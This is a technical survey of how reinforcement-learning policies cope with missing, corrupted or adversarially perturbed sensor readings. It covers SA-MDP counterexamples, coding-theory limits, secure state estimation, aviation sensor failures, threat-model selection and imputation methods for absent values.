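The three-state counterexample from Zhang and colleagues shows how much return an agent can lose when an adversary misreports its state. The states form a ring, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the next. In S1, moving earns 1 and staying earns nothing. In S2 and S3, staying earns 1 and moving earns nothing. The adversary may report any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and without an adversary the agent gets it from every state by moving in S1 and staying in S2 and S3. The adversary can reduce this policy's return to zero by reporting S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3.

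The table gives the worst-case value of several policies from each starting state. The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last two follow from their definitions.

| Policy | Start in S1 | Start in S2 | Start in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
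| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

No stationary policy, meaning one that responds to the current observation in the same way at every step, is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, so it could never move when in those states. Since the adversary can report S1 in both, the policy could not move after a report of S1 either. It would always stay, and would earn nothing from S1, where deciding by coin toss earns 50.

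Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would change this. The last row suggests that it might, because an agent that knows it starts in S1 can earn the full 100 by following a fixed plan and ignoring the reports, while the best stationary policy earns only about 60.7 from S1. But the same plan earns nothing from S3, and Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, prove that no policy with memory is best from every state either. To earn anything from S1 when the reports are true, the agent must at some point move after a run of reports of S1. If the agent starts in S3 instead, an adversary can produce the same run. The agent then leaves a state where it should have stayed, and earns less than 100.

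The problem becomes easier if the designer knows how likely each starting state is. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) notes, citing earlier work, that a policy with the best worst-case value then exists. In the ring, if all three starting states are equally likely, always staying is best and earns 66.7 on average, whereas an agent that is sure to start in S1 should begin by moving. Kaplowitz and colleagues also show that max–min equals min–max in this setting if both sides can remember everything they have observed and can randomize their choices.

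This is the same equation as for fixed masks, but the reason for it is different. With fixed and visible masks, one policy is the best response to every choice the adversary can make. In an SA-MDP, the best policy may resemble random play in rock-paper-scissors, which breaks even on average against any opponent but is not the best response to someone who always plays rock. There is therefore no general reason to expect training against randomly chosen errors to produce the policy that does best against the worst errors.

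Kaplowitz and colleagues saw the advantage of a fixed plan when they tested their method on the Atari game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. From the usual start, the agent could play the first 12 decisions perfectly without using the screen, so altering the screen had no effect. They then made the start uncertain by choosing between two similar-looking positions. The game was worth 0.857 to the agent without an adversary and 0.759 with an adversary when neither side had memory. When both sides had memory, which helped the agent detect false reports, it was worth 0.817.

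Memory can also help the adversary more than the agent. In a small two-step game that the same researchers built, the value to the agent fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory, because the adversary could adapt its report to the agent's first action. Solving such games exactly is also slow, and in their tests on random games, every two additional steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30.

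### Lost sensors and lying sensors

Coding theory, which studies how to send messages over unreliable channels, quantifies how much it helps to know which symbols were corrupted. A symbol that arrives marked as unreadable is called an erasure, and one that arrives changed but unmarked is called an error. If any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the receiver can restore up to D − 1 erasures, because any two valid messages still differ in at least one of the remaining places. The receiver corrects errors by picking the valid message closest to the one that arrived, which is sure to be right only if fewer than D/2 places have changed.

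The two beacons at the junction form a small code of this kind. The valid readings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ in two places, so the code can correct one erasure but no errors. This is why a dead beacon did no harm when it was flagged but reduced the guarantee to 75% when it was not.

An agent needs more redundant sensors to tolerate false readings than missing ones. With two thermometers in the same room, it can lose one and still know the temperature. If one may give a false reading, the agent can tell from two that something is wrong but not which to believe, so it needs a third to outvote the false one. With n thermometers, it can tolerate up to n − 1 losses, but only fewer than n/2 false readings.

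Adding thermometers does not reduce the worst-case error if all of them may be off by ε in the same direction. Let ε be half a degree, and suppose a hundred thermometers read 20.5. The room could be at either 20 or 21 degrees and give the same readings, so no estimate can guarantee an error of less than half a degree. Extra sensors are a natural defence against missing readings and isolated false readings, but a shared error calls for more accurate sensors.

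In control engineering, secure state estimation extends the rule for missing and corrupted sensors to systems whose state changes over time. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) defines a system as s-sparse observable if the remaining sensors still determine its state after any s of them are removed. The readings can come from several time steps, so two position readings can also reveal a speed. When s sensors may be corrupted, the state can be recovered exactly only if the system is 2s-sparse observable. Recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are under attack.

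How many sensor failures a system can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose a cart rolls at constant speed and has two position sensors and three speed sensors. Its speed can be worked out from successive position readings, but its position cannot be worked out from speed readings alone, so the position is lost if both position sensors fail. The cart can therefore tolerate the loss of any one sensor, but not of every pair. It also cannot correct for even one false sensor, because if one position sensor is consistently a metre off, the speed readings do not show which of the two is right.

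*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains this rule through coding theory. In one of its examples, any two of five sensors are enough to determine the state, so the system can tolerate the loss of any three, but an attacker can defeat it by falsifying two. Suppose two possible states produce the same reading on the first sensor and different readings on the other four. If the attacker changes two of those four readings to match the wrong state, each state matches two of the four, and the first reading matches both states, so the system can't tell which is correct.

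Noise makes false readings harder to detect, since even sensors that are not under attack no longer agree exactly. Mishra and colleagues therefore run a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a state from noisy readings, on different subsets of the sensors. They look for a subset whose readings stay consistent over a long period with the estimate computed from them. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them under attack, only one of the ten possible groups of three passed this test, and it was the group with no attacked sensors.

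Given enough redundancy and time, false readings do no more damage than missing ones. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2k sensors, their estimate becomes essentially as accurate as one from the least informative set of sensors left after k losses. Nobody could guarantee better, even knowing which sensors were corrupted, because the attacker could make those sensors output zero. The proof assumes a linear system with known dynamics and an attacker who does not switch sensors. A walking robot is not linear, and it may fall before it has collected enough readings to identify the corrupted sensor. However, these rules are for recovering the state exactly, and a policy can often act well without that.

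### How signatures turn lies into losses

Cryptographic signatures can limit an attacker to removing readings instead of forging them. If sensors sign their readings, as Koyuncu and colleagues assume, an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for a changed value, so the receiver can discard any reading whose signature fails and flag it as missing. Tampering then causes an erasure instead of an error, and the same group of sensors can tolerate about twice as many erasures as errors.

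Koyuncu and colleagues make this argument about training data, but it also applies to live readings with further precautions. An attacker could record a genuine reading and resend it later, so the signature should also cover the time or a sequence number. A signature protects a reading only once the sensor has signed it. Someone can still hold a lighter under a thermometer, and a sensor that has drifted will attach valid signatures to wrong values. Signatures therefore don't protect against the small errors in every reading that the ℓ∞ model describes if those errors arise in the sensors.

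Signing a reading doesn't hide its value, so an attacker on the network may be able to read each value before deciding whether to block it. The gaps can then depend on the missing values, as they did with the adversary that deleted only readings of +1. In that case, a fixed mask no longer models them correctly. Encrypting the readings makes this kind of selection harder.

### People who withhold data in their own interest

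Whether a value is missing can also depend on the value itself when nobody is trying to do damage. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies applicants to American colleges, who usually have to submit a score from at least one of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result. The college cannot distinguish them from applicants who took only one test.

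In a simplified example, each score is either high or low. Based on past data with honest reporting, the college would like to accept everyone with a high SAT score and those who took only the ACT and did well, but reject applicants with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. If it announces this rule, the applicants it wants to reject will leave out their SAT score and get in. The best rule that accounts for this behaviour accepts only applicants with a high SAT score, so it also turns away honest applicants who took only the ACT.

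Using a separate best predictor for each pattern of missing values would fail here, even though the college can see which scores are missing, because the college's own rule creates some of the gaps. The college has to commit to its rule first, and each applicant then chooses what to reveal, knowing both the rule and their own scores. Modelling the applicants as a worst-case adversary would be too pessimistic, because such an adversary would also hide the good scores of strong candidates, which the candidates themselves would never do.

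Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if revealing more never leads to a worse decision for the applicant. They prove that the college loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, since every other rule leads to the same decisions as some truthful one once applicants have responded to it. Any truthful classifier is equivalent to a group of simpler classifiers, each of which uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. The applicant gets in if any classifier in the group accepts. For larger numbers of features, they train a version of logistic regression with only positive features and positive weights, so that leaving a feature out can never raise the score.

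Deliberate omission is a problem only because some values are missing for innocent reasons. If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who left out a score, and nobody would gain by leaving one out. The same reasoning applies to a controller that slows a factory line when a machine gets too hot. An operator paid by output has a reason to unplug the temperature sensor on a hot day. If the controller treats a missing temperature as the highest plausible one, the operator gains nothing by unplugging the sensor, but the line also slows whenever the sensor fails by accident.

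## Choosing a threat model for a given deployment failure

An engineer who expects someone to unplug a thermometer needs a different threat model from one who expects the thermometer to read two degrees low. The engineer can usually choose the right model by asking the following seven questions in order. A channel here means one stream of readings.

1. Is the value absent or wrong?
2. Does anything flag the fault?
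3. How many channels fail together?
4. How large is the error?
5. How long does it last?
6. Does the fault depend on the state?
7. Does anyone choose it?

The first questions are whether data are missing and whether the missing data are flagged, because the answers determine what information the policy has. Two air accidents illustrate the difference, although both involved conventional flight computers rather than trained policies.

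### Lost airspeed and a false angle of attack

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three pitot probes, which are tubes facing into the airflow. The flight control computers normally use the median of the three speeds, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject them and switch to a control mode with fewer protections.

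On Air France flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the two copilots lost control. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

The probes gave wrong values, which the computers compared and turned into missing values. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the control system was reacting as designed. But the crew still had to fly without a reliable airspeed, and BEA lists among the causes that they did not connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it. Flagging a value as missing helps only if the pilot or policy has a good response to that particular gap.

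Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX with 189 people on board, crashed in October 2018 after a sensor repeatedly gave wrong readings. The aircraft has a sensor on each side that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it relied on only one sensor. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that at one point the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. In the last six and a half minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots repeatedly trimmed it back up.

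Bellamy (2019), a journalist's summary of the findings, lists a misaligned sensor among the causes, along with design flaws and failures of training and oversight. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators also attributed the second 737 MAX crash, five months later, to a false angle-of-attack reading from a single source. The US regulator listed the use of a single sensor first among the safety issues (FAA, 2021).

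A disagreement of 21 degrees between two sensors proves that at least one is wrong. Software that compared them could have treated the angle as missing. Without that comparison, the failure fits sparse arbitrary corruption, in which a few readings can take any value and the rest stay correct. The error is far too large for a realistic ℓ∞ box, and adversarial missingness assumes that the policy knows which reading to distrust.

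### Detectors that report an empty road

Some sensors fail by reporting zero. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a policy to control the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. The policy receives queue lengths, so a zero from a failed detector looks the same as a zero from a working detector on an empty lane. This failure is a deletion with a misleading fill value and no mask indicator. Rodrigues and Azevedo therefore added the time since each group of lanes last had a green light, an input that no detector fault can corrupt. It gives the policy a reason to serve a group whose queue appears to be empty.

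Engineers can often build the missing flag in software. The last digits of a joint sensor's readings normally flicker with noise, so a reading that stays exactly the same for 50 steps while the robot is walking has probably frozen. Marking that reading as missing gives the policy an easier problem, for the same reasons that erasures are easier to correct than errors.

### Small errors and holes in depth images

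Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, have both kinds of fault. Their measurements are slightly wrong, and their images contain holes where the camera returns no distance. Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, tested which fault harms a trained policy more.

The researchers first measured a real camera on the wrist of a robot arm. At the distance where their simulated arm works, these measurements imply an error of about 0.19 millimetres, with 16.4% of the image missing. A second camera on a fixed mount had errors 15 times as large, but only 2.1% of its image was missing. They then introduced the two faults separately in a simulator, where the arm had to pick up a cube or stack one cube on another. The policy learned by copying demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. They tried three image-processing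 networks, one trained from scratch and two pretrained (DINOv2 and MoGe-2), and trained every version eight times.

The first row below gives the success rate with colour images alone. The other rows give the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Depth images | Pick up, from scratch | Pick up, DINOv2 | Pick up, MoGe-2 | Stack, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 76.2% | 69.0% | 43.9% |
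| Normal noise, no holes | +9.9 | +9.9 | +10.0 | +19.3 |
| 20 times the noise, no holes | +11.0 | +7.3 | +5.6 | – |
| Normal noise and holes | −1.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 | +6.4 |
| Holes filled and marked as valid | +7.1 | +7.4 | +10.6 | – |
| Holes only after training | −4.1 | −14.2 | −27.1 | – |

Holes removed most or all of the benefit of depth, while noise at 20 times the normal level left much of it. An engineer who chose between the two cameras by precision would have picked the one with eight times as many holes. But the noise was random and independent from pixel to pixel, so the experiment did not test how the policy would perform against an adversary who combines small errors in the worst way.

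The policy also received a validity mask, which marks each pixel as measured or missing, and this mask was part of the problem. When Rasool and colleagues filled each hole with the nearest measured distance, most of the benefit returned if they marked the filled pixels as valid, but it did not return if they left them marked as missing. An ideal policy could never do worse with the mask, because the mask only adds information. They attribute the result to training with part of every wrist image marked as missing, which they say produced a policy that hardly used depth at all, though they did not examine the network's internals to confirm this.

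Performance fell most when networks were trained on complete images and holes appeared only at deployment. Holes covering 0.5% of the image then lowered performance by 3.6 to 10.1 points compared with complete depth. When holes were as common as in the real camera's images, both pretrained networks did worse than they would have without a depth camera.

### How many channels fail together

A single fault can corrupt several readings. BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet when ice blocks a probe. The indicated airspeed falls from 272 to 97 knots, the altitude reading drops by about 300 feet, the outside temperature reading rises from −54 to −31 °C, and the wind reading changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind. The computer uses the same pressure measurement for all four. The blocked probe would look like four faults to a policy that received these readings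 as separate inputs.

The budget k should therefore count faults instead of features. Suppose each of the walker's legs sends its three joint angles and three joint velocities through one cable, and the torso sends its five readings through another. A broken leg cable removes six features. An adversary who may remove up to six features has 21,778 masks to choose from, but if the adversary may only cut at most one cable, there are four, including no cut. The other masks take up training time and may make the worst-case return look lower than it would be with any one cable broken.

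In Rodrigues and Azevedo's junction, the policy receives only the longest queue in each group of lanes. If one lane's detector fails, a queue in a neighbouring lane may still show that the group needs a green light. For policies trained with failures and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the average travel time was 202 seconds when all the detectors worked and 222 seconds when about a sixth were out at any time. It rose to 286 seconds when the same share of whole groups failed, which was still slightly better than the 300 seconds under a conventional sensor-driven controller with no failures.

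For policies that read images, a fault usually removes a whole camera. Ismkhan and Bouchahcia (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning*, test a robot arm that receives a written instruction and images from two cameras, one viewing the scene and one in its hand. They remove one camera at a time. Each removal counts here as one deleted group, even though it deletes thousands of pixels.

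The choice of k also depends on whether faults are independent. If each of 17 sensors has a 0.1% chance of failing during a mission, independently of the others, two or more fail in about one mission in 7,400, so planning for a single loss covers almost every mission. The A330's three probes were separate, and each had its own heating controller, but all three flew through the same ice. A median vote does not help if ice lowers two of the speeds by a similar amount, because the median is then one of the wrong speeds. The A330 also switches control modes if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which catches some of these cases.

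### How large the error is and how long it lasts

Some errors have a firm limit. If a sensor divides a joint's range of 180 degrees into 1,024 steps and rounds to the nearest one, it is never wrong by more than 0.09 degrees. This quantisation error affects every joint at once, so an ℓ∞ box describes it well. The box should have a separate ε for each sensor, matched to that sensor's accuracy. The box will usually be too pessimistic, because rounding errors mostly cancel out.

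A manufacturer's tolerance may not be a firm limit. If each of 17 sensors stays within its tolerance 95% of the time, independently of the others, a box drawn at those tolerances would contain the true state only 42% of the time, because all 17 sensors must be within tolerance at once.

An offset is an error that stays constant, such as the error from a joint sensor mounted one degree off. An offset smaller than ε lies inside the box, but an ℓ∞ adversary can also change the error at every step, which may do much more damage. If a controller calculates a joint's speed from two angles measured 8 milliseconds apart, a constant offset cancels in the subtraction. But an adversary who shifts one angle up by 0.01 radians and the next one down by the same amount changes the calculated speed by 2.5 radians per second.

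*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studies offsets that are unknown to the agent, differ between readings and stay constant within each episode, such as a daily calibration error in each joint of an industrial robot. In a large simulated maze, a standard policy trained on recorded data scored 3.5 on average, and a policy trained to withstand corrupted readings scored 2.8. Adding a method that estimates the offset raised the standard policy's score to 38.8 and the robust policy's to 71.9. Robust training therefore helped only after the estimation method had removed most of the error.

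The method uses the agent's movements as well as forecasts based on past offsets. If the agent takes three steps north and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall, whatever its position reading was. Much of this reasoning would fail against an ℓ∞ adversary, because the error could change between steps. Bounded bias, a constant error of limited size, is the better model here. Drift is an offset that grows slowly, so its limit depends on the time since the last calibration. A sensor that drifts by up to 0.01 units a day needs an allowance of 0.3 units if technicians recalibrate it every 30 days.

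When values are missing, the length of the gaps matters as much as their frequency. Rodrigues and Azevedo give a working detector a 1% chance of failing at each step and a failed one a 5% chance of recovering. About a sixth of the detectors are then out at any time, and an outage lasts 20 steps on average. If each reading went missing independently with a probability of one sixth, the average gap would last only 1.2 steps, and repeating the previous reading would often be enough. A test with independent gaps can therefore miss the effects of long outages.

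The length of outages matters, but longer outages are not always harder to handle. Making outages ten times as long, at the same overall rate, changed the average travel time by at most 11 seconds for policies trained with dropout. For policies trained without dropout, travel time rose from 355 to 437 seconds when whole groups failed, but fell from 315 to 259 seconds when single lanes failed.

A short outage can also have lasting effects. BEA says that ice usually blocks a probe for only a minute or two, but Air France 447 stayed in a stall until it hit the sea. Masking a reading for the whole episode suits a broken sensor, but for a temporary fault the test should continue after the reading returns, because the policy may still have to recover.

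### When the fault depends on the state

The holes in the depth experiment were random square blocks, redrawn for every frame. Real holes are less random because the wrist camera calculates distance by matching surface texture between two views, which can fail on shiny or transparent objects. A robot reaching for a drinking glass may lose the depth of the glass. Rasool and colleagues also placed holes where the real camera tended to leave them, and success changed by at most 2.2 points. But by then the policies were barely using depth, so this is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter.

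The A330's stall warning shows how dangerous missing data can be. It relies on angle-of-attack sensors, which need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat their readings as invalid and the warning stops when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Silence can therefore mean that the aircraft is flying normally, or that it has stalled so badly that its measured airspeeds have fallen below that threshold.

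The missing angle is MAR if the policy receives a correct airspeed reading, and MNAR if it doesn't. With that reading, the policy can learn that a missing angle at 50 knots is a sign of danger. In either case, training with gaps that are independent of the state would teach the policy that a missing angle carries no information.

### Whether an attacker would cut sensors or nudge them

Stahlhofen and colleagues suggest that disabled sensors may be the more likely threat. They give no figures on real attacks to support this, but we can compare what each attacker would need.

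An attacker can disable a sensor with pliers or tape. Finding the most damaging sensor to disable takes some knowledge of the policy, but it is not hard to guess that a delivery robot depends on its front camera. Shifting every reading requires control of the data on its way to the policy. An attacker with that control could write in any values, and would have little reason to keep the changes small unless a monitoring system flagged larger ones.

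The argument therefore works well for attackers with physical access. It does not account for attackers who break into the robot's network and put large false values into a few channels, which can do more harm than deleting the real readings. Sparse arbitrary corruption is the natural model for that attack unless the sensors sign their readings.

Stahlhofen and colleagues are right that people may overlook a missing reading, but in their experiments the policy receives a mask indicator that marks missing readings. Any software that can set this indicator can also alert an operator. If a sensor fails and the software doesn't detect it, the policy receives an unmarked zero, a different failure from the one they train for.

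### Cameras and the limits of norm bounds

An ℓ∞ bound is easier to justify for cameras. An attacker who can alter an image file may want the change to be invisible, and limiting the change to each pixel is a reasonable way to model that. Image policies also have thousands of inputs, so tiny changes can add up, as they did in the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues.

But an attacker can also change an image in ways that a small norm bound doesn't cover. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined driving-simulator images after an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 15/255, about 6% of the brightness range. The images were visibly noisy, but the pedestrians were still in the same places. The researchers then produced realistic images with altered content, for example with the pedestrians gone. These images cut the agents'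 total reward by more than half in various tasks, even with defences that had withstood norm-bounded attacks. The researchers conclude that those defences had looked strong partly because the earlier attacks could barely change what an image meant.

Raising ε enough to let the adversary erase an object can also let it make the images useless to any policy. Erasing a dark figure from a bright road may change some pixels by half their range, and an adversary that can change every pixel that much can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The attacker in this study also knew the policy, its defences and the true state at every step, so the results show how much damage is possible but not how likely it is. Even without an attacker, a parked van can hide a pedestrian while the camera delivers a normal image.

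### The questions applied to common failures

Satellite navigation can fail through jamming or spoofing, and the two need different threat models. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver reports a false position as if it were correct. A spoofer can begin near the true position and move the reported one away at half a metre per second. A check for sudden jumps would not detect this drift, but after ten minutes the error would be 300 metres. Comparing the position with wheel speeds or motion sensors may expose the false signal, and the software can then treat it as missing.

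The models in this table follow from the definitions and the cases above.

| Failure | What the policy receives | Fitting model | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | No value, with a flag | Adversarial missingness with a fixed mask, or random outages if failure rates are known | The other readings stay correct and the sensor stays dead |
| Stuck or zero reading without a flag | A believable false value | Sparse arbitrary corruption | The error has no useful limit; a check that detects it turns it into a missing value |
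| Offset or drift | Readings with a constant or slowly growing error | Bounded bias | The agent can estimate an error that persists |
| Calibration tolerance or quantisation | Every reading slightly wrong | ℓ∞ box with a separate ε for each sensor | The errors have known limits and affect many channels at once |
| Packet loss in bursts | Temporary gaps, usually detectable | Random outages with realistic lengths | Nobody chooses the gaps, and network logs can supply their frequency and length |
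| Shared power or bus failure | A whole group of readings missing | Removal of groups | One fault removes every sensor on the same supply or data line |
| Camera occlusion | No useful image, or a normal-looking one with something hidden | Removal of the whole camera if flagged; otherwise state-dependent missingness | What the camera cannot see depends on where objects and the robot's own arm are |
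| Satellite-navigation jamming | No position | Removal of everything the receiver supplies, for as long as the jamming lasts | The attacker can block the signal but does not choose a false value |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | A false position that looks valid | Sparse arbitrary corruption | The attacker chooses the value, while independent sensors stay correct |
| Invisible attack on camera pixels | An image with tiny changes everywhere | ℓ∞ box with an adaptive adversary | The attacker can alter every pixel in every frame but must keep each change small |

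### Worst cases without an attacker

Most of these failures happen without an adversary. If the engineer knows how often each one happens, the natural goal is a high average return at those rates. A worst-case model can still be the right choice if the rates are unknown or if one outcome is intolerable.

Suppose policy A earns 4,000 per episode except when one particular sensor is missing, in which case the robot falls and earns 400. Policy B earns 3,700 whichever sensor is missing. A has the higher average if that sensor is missing in fewer than about 8% of episodes, but on a new machine with no service history, the failure rate may not be known. The worst-case return is useful here because the average over the planned masks cannot fall below it, whatever the failure rates are. It is 3,700 for B and only 400 for A.

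The engineer can be less cautious if they know roughly how often the sensor is missing. If tests on similar machines suggest that it is missing in 2% to 10% of episodes, the engineer can compare the policies at 10%, where A averages 3,640. B still scores higher, but by 60 points instead of 3,300. If the upper limit were 5%, A would average at least 3,820 and would be the better choice.

That calculation assumes that many good episodes can make up for a bad one. If the robot carries patients and a fall could kill someone, B may be the better choice even if the sensor fails only once in a thousand episodes. The engineer still has to decide which failures to include in the threat model. If the adversary may remove every sensor at once, the robot will probably fall under either policy, so comparing them doesn't help the engineer choose. For that failure, the robot needs a safe way to stop that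 does not depend on the policy.

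## Handling absent values: fill, flag, estimate or remember

A policy has to choose an action at every step, even when a sensor reading is missing. The designer can replace the missing reading with a constant, flag it as missing, estimate it from other data, or give the policy a memory of earlier readings. The choice depends first on whether the gaps occur in the training data or during deployment, because a method that repairs incomplete training data may not help a policy when readings are missing in deployment.

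### Gaps in training and gaps in deployment

A policy that chooses drug doses might learn from old hospital records. If a patient's 10 a.m. blood pressure is missing, an analyst can estimate it from the 9 a.m. and 11 a.m. values, but a policy choosing a dose at 10 a.m. has only the earlier value. The analyst can also discard incomplete records, inspect the estimates and start again if they look wrong. An agent that learns while it acts can rarely do this. Chasalow and colleagues point out that refitting a model at every step takes a lot of computation, and that in a mobile health study the researchers must fix the algorithm in advance and let it run without human checks.

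Filling the gaps in the training records also doesn't prepare the policy for missing values when it is used, because it has only trained on complete inputs. The depth-camera policies in the previous section did worst in this situation. Simulated data have no gaps, so the designer has to add some on purpose.

### A constant, with or without a flag

Filling a gap with a constant needs no model and almost no computation. It is reasonable when gaps are rare and the constant is close to the usual reading. A mask indicator shows whether a zero is a real reading or a filled gap, but it adds one input per feature.

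Stahlhofen and colleagues chose zeros with a mask indicator over a learned estimate to introduce as little bias as possible. An estimate can be right on average and still lead to a bad action. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be one metre to the left or right of a robot's path, and the sensor that locates it fails. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is zero, which puts the obstacle straight ahead, where it never is. A policy that treats this estimate as a real reading will swerve, and half the time it will hit the obstacle. If a flag marks the reading as missing, the policy can learn that driving straight on is safe.

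When the number of states is finite, a flag amounts to adding "missing" as one more value of each feature. A grid with eight columns, eight rows and three colours has 192 states, or 324 once each feature can also be "missing". An agent that stores a separate estimate for every state has to learn what to do in all 324.

### One estimate or several

Most reinforcement learning methods for missing data estimate the absent values, then train the agent on the completed observations, according to the short survey by Stahlhofen and colleagues. Single imputation inserts one estimate, which the agent treats as a real reading. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values. In the obstacle example, about half the draws would put the obstacle on the left, half on the right and none in the middle. Statisticians run their analysis once on each completed dataset and use the spread of the results to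 measure the uncertainty from the gaps.

Chasalow and colleagues adapted this idea to Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of values Q(s,a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and the learning rate α scales the adjustment. If part of s is missing, the agent doesn't know which entry to adjust.

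One agent keeps K parallel histories, each with its own guesses for the missing values. It draws each guess from a learned model of state transitions, using the action, the observed features and the previous state in that history. It then updates the value-table entry for each guessed state with a learning rate of α/K. If seven of ten guesses put the agent beside a pond and three put it in the water, the first state gets seven tenths of the adjustment and the second gets three tenths. To act, the agent finds the best action in each history and picks one of these K actions at random. The histories agree again when a complete observation arrives.

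The experiments used the 192-state grid, where the colour warned of nearby water. The reward for reaching the goal was 100, with penalties of 1 for each step and 10 for stepping in the water. Wind and flooding made the results of actions uncertain. Each of the three features went missing independently with the same probability. At low rates of missingness, all the methods performed similarly. At higher rates, using ten histories gave more reward, shorter paths and fewer steps in the water than single imputation, repeating the last observed values, acting at random during gaps, or treating "missing" as a value. Going from one history to five helped more than going from five to ten.

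Single imputation was competitive with the simpler methods until each feature was missing 40% of the time, a rate at which 78% of observations have at least one gap. Beyond that it did very badly. One likely reason is that the agent bases each guess on the one before, so a wrong guess leads to more wrong guesses. Treating "missing" as a value became less effective as gaps grew more common, but its performance recovered at the highest rates. Chasalow and colleagues suspect that a few mostly blank states then account for most of the agent's experience, which leaves it with less to learn.

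The ranking changed when gaps carried information. In one version, readings went missing half the time in a foggy corner of the grid and never elsewhere, so any gap meant the agent was in the fog. Treating "missing" as a value did at least as well as multiple imputation that added its guesses to the data used to fit its model. That model had few complete observations from the fog, so it tended to place the agent outside it, and adding those guesses to the data reinforced the error. Multiple imputation still did well when its model was fitted only to complete observations. The researchers call all these results preliminary. They averaged five runs per setting in one small world and reported each method at its best settings.

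### Readings the policy can do without

Imputation estimates the missing reading, but the policy only needs to choose the right action. Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-relevant observability*, calls a missing component "relatively ignorable" if leaving it out does not change the expected value of the relevant estimate, which in Q-learning is the estimated return. For example, a doctor may have to choose between chemotherapy and immunotherapy without knowing a patient's genetic markers. The doctor can still choose well if the markers affect how fast the disease progresses but not which treatment works better. But if a mutation makes immunotherapy the better choice, patients with the same symptoms need different treatments, and the doctor needs the missing marker to choose correctly.

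Bleile argues that Q-learning on the observed features alone converges to the best policy when the missing features are relatively ignorable, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every observed state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. In a test on a two-by-two grid, the agent could observe its position but not a hidden mode. The average return was 9.79 when the mode had no effect and 7.06 when one mode reversed every movement.

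Bleile also says informally that the condition means the best action is the same whatever the missing value is. This guarantees that a good policy exists without the missing reading, but not that Q-learning will find it. An example that is not in the paper shows why. A robot with a full battery stands at a fork. The short road earns 1 and drains the battery, while the long road earns nothing and leaves it full. Both lead to a gate where the robot can only continue, which earns 10 with a full battery and nothing with an empty one. The best plan is to take the long road, even without a battery reading. But without that reading, Q-learning stores a single value for the gate, averaged over arrivals by both roads. The short road therefore looks better by 1, and the robot earns 1 instead of 10. It would learn the right plan if it could remember which road it had taken.

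An adversary gains nothing by deleting a reading the policy can do without, so it will target the readings the policy needs. A redundant reading becomes necessary once its backup is missing.

### Remembering earlier readings

In principle, the best memory is a belief state, the list of probabilities described in the first section. Computing it exactly requires a model of the environment and is usually too slow for a robot with many continuous readings. Designers therefore tend to train a neural network that receives past observations and let it learn what to remember.

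A policy with memory can reuse the missing sensor's last value, which is useful for a short time, or combine readings from other sensors over several steps. If the walker loses its knee velocity, the policy can still calculate it from the last two knee angles. A missing angle is harder to recover because the policy has to add up velocities from a known starting pose, and a constant error of 0.1 radians per second would put the estimate off by 0.8 radians by the end of an eight-second episode.

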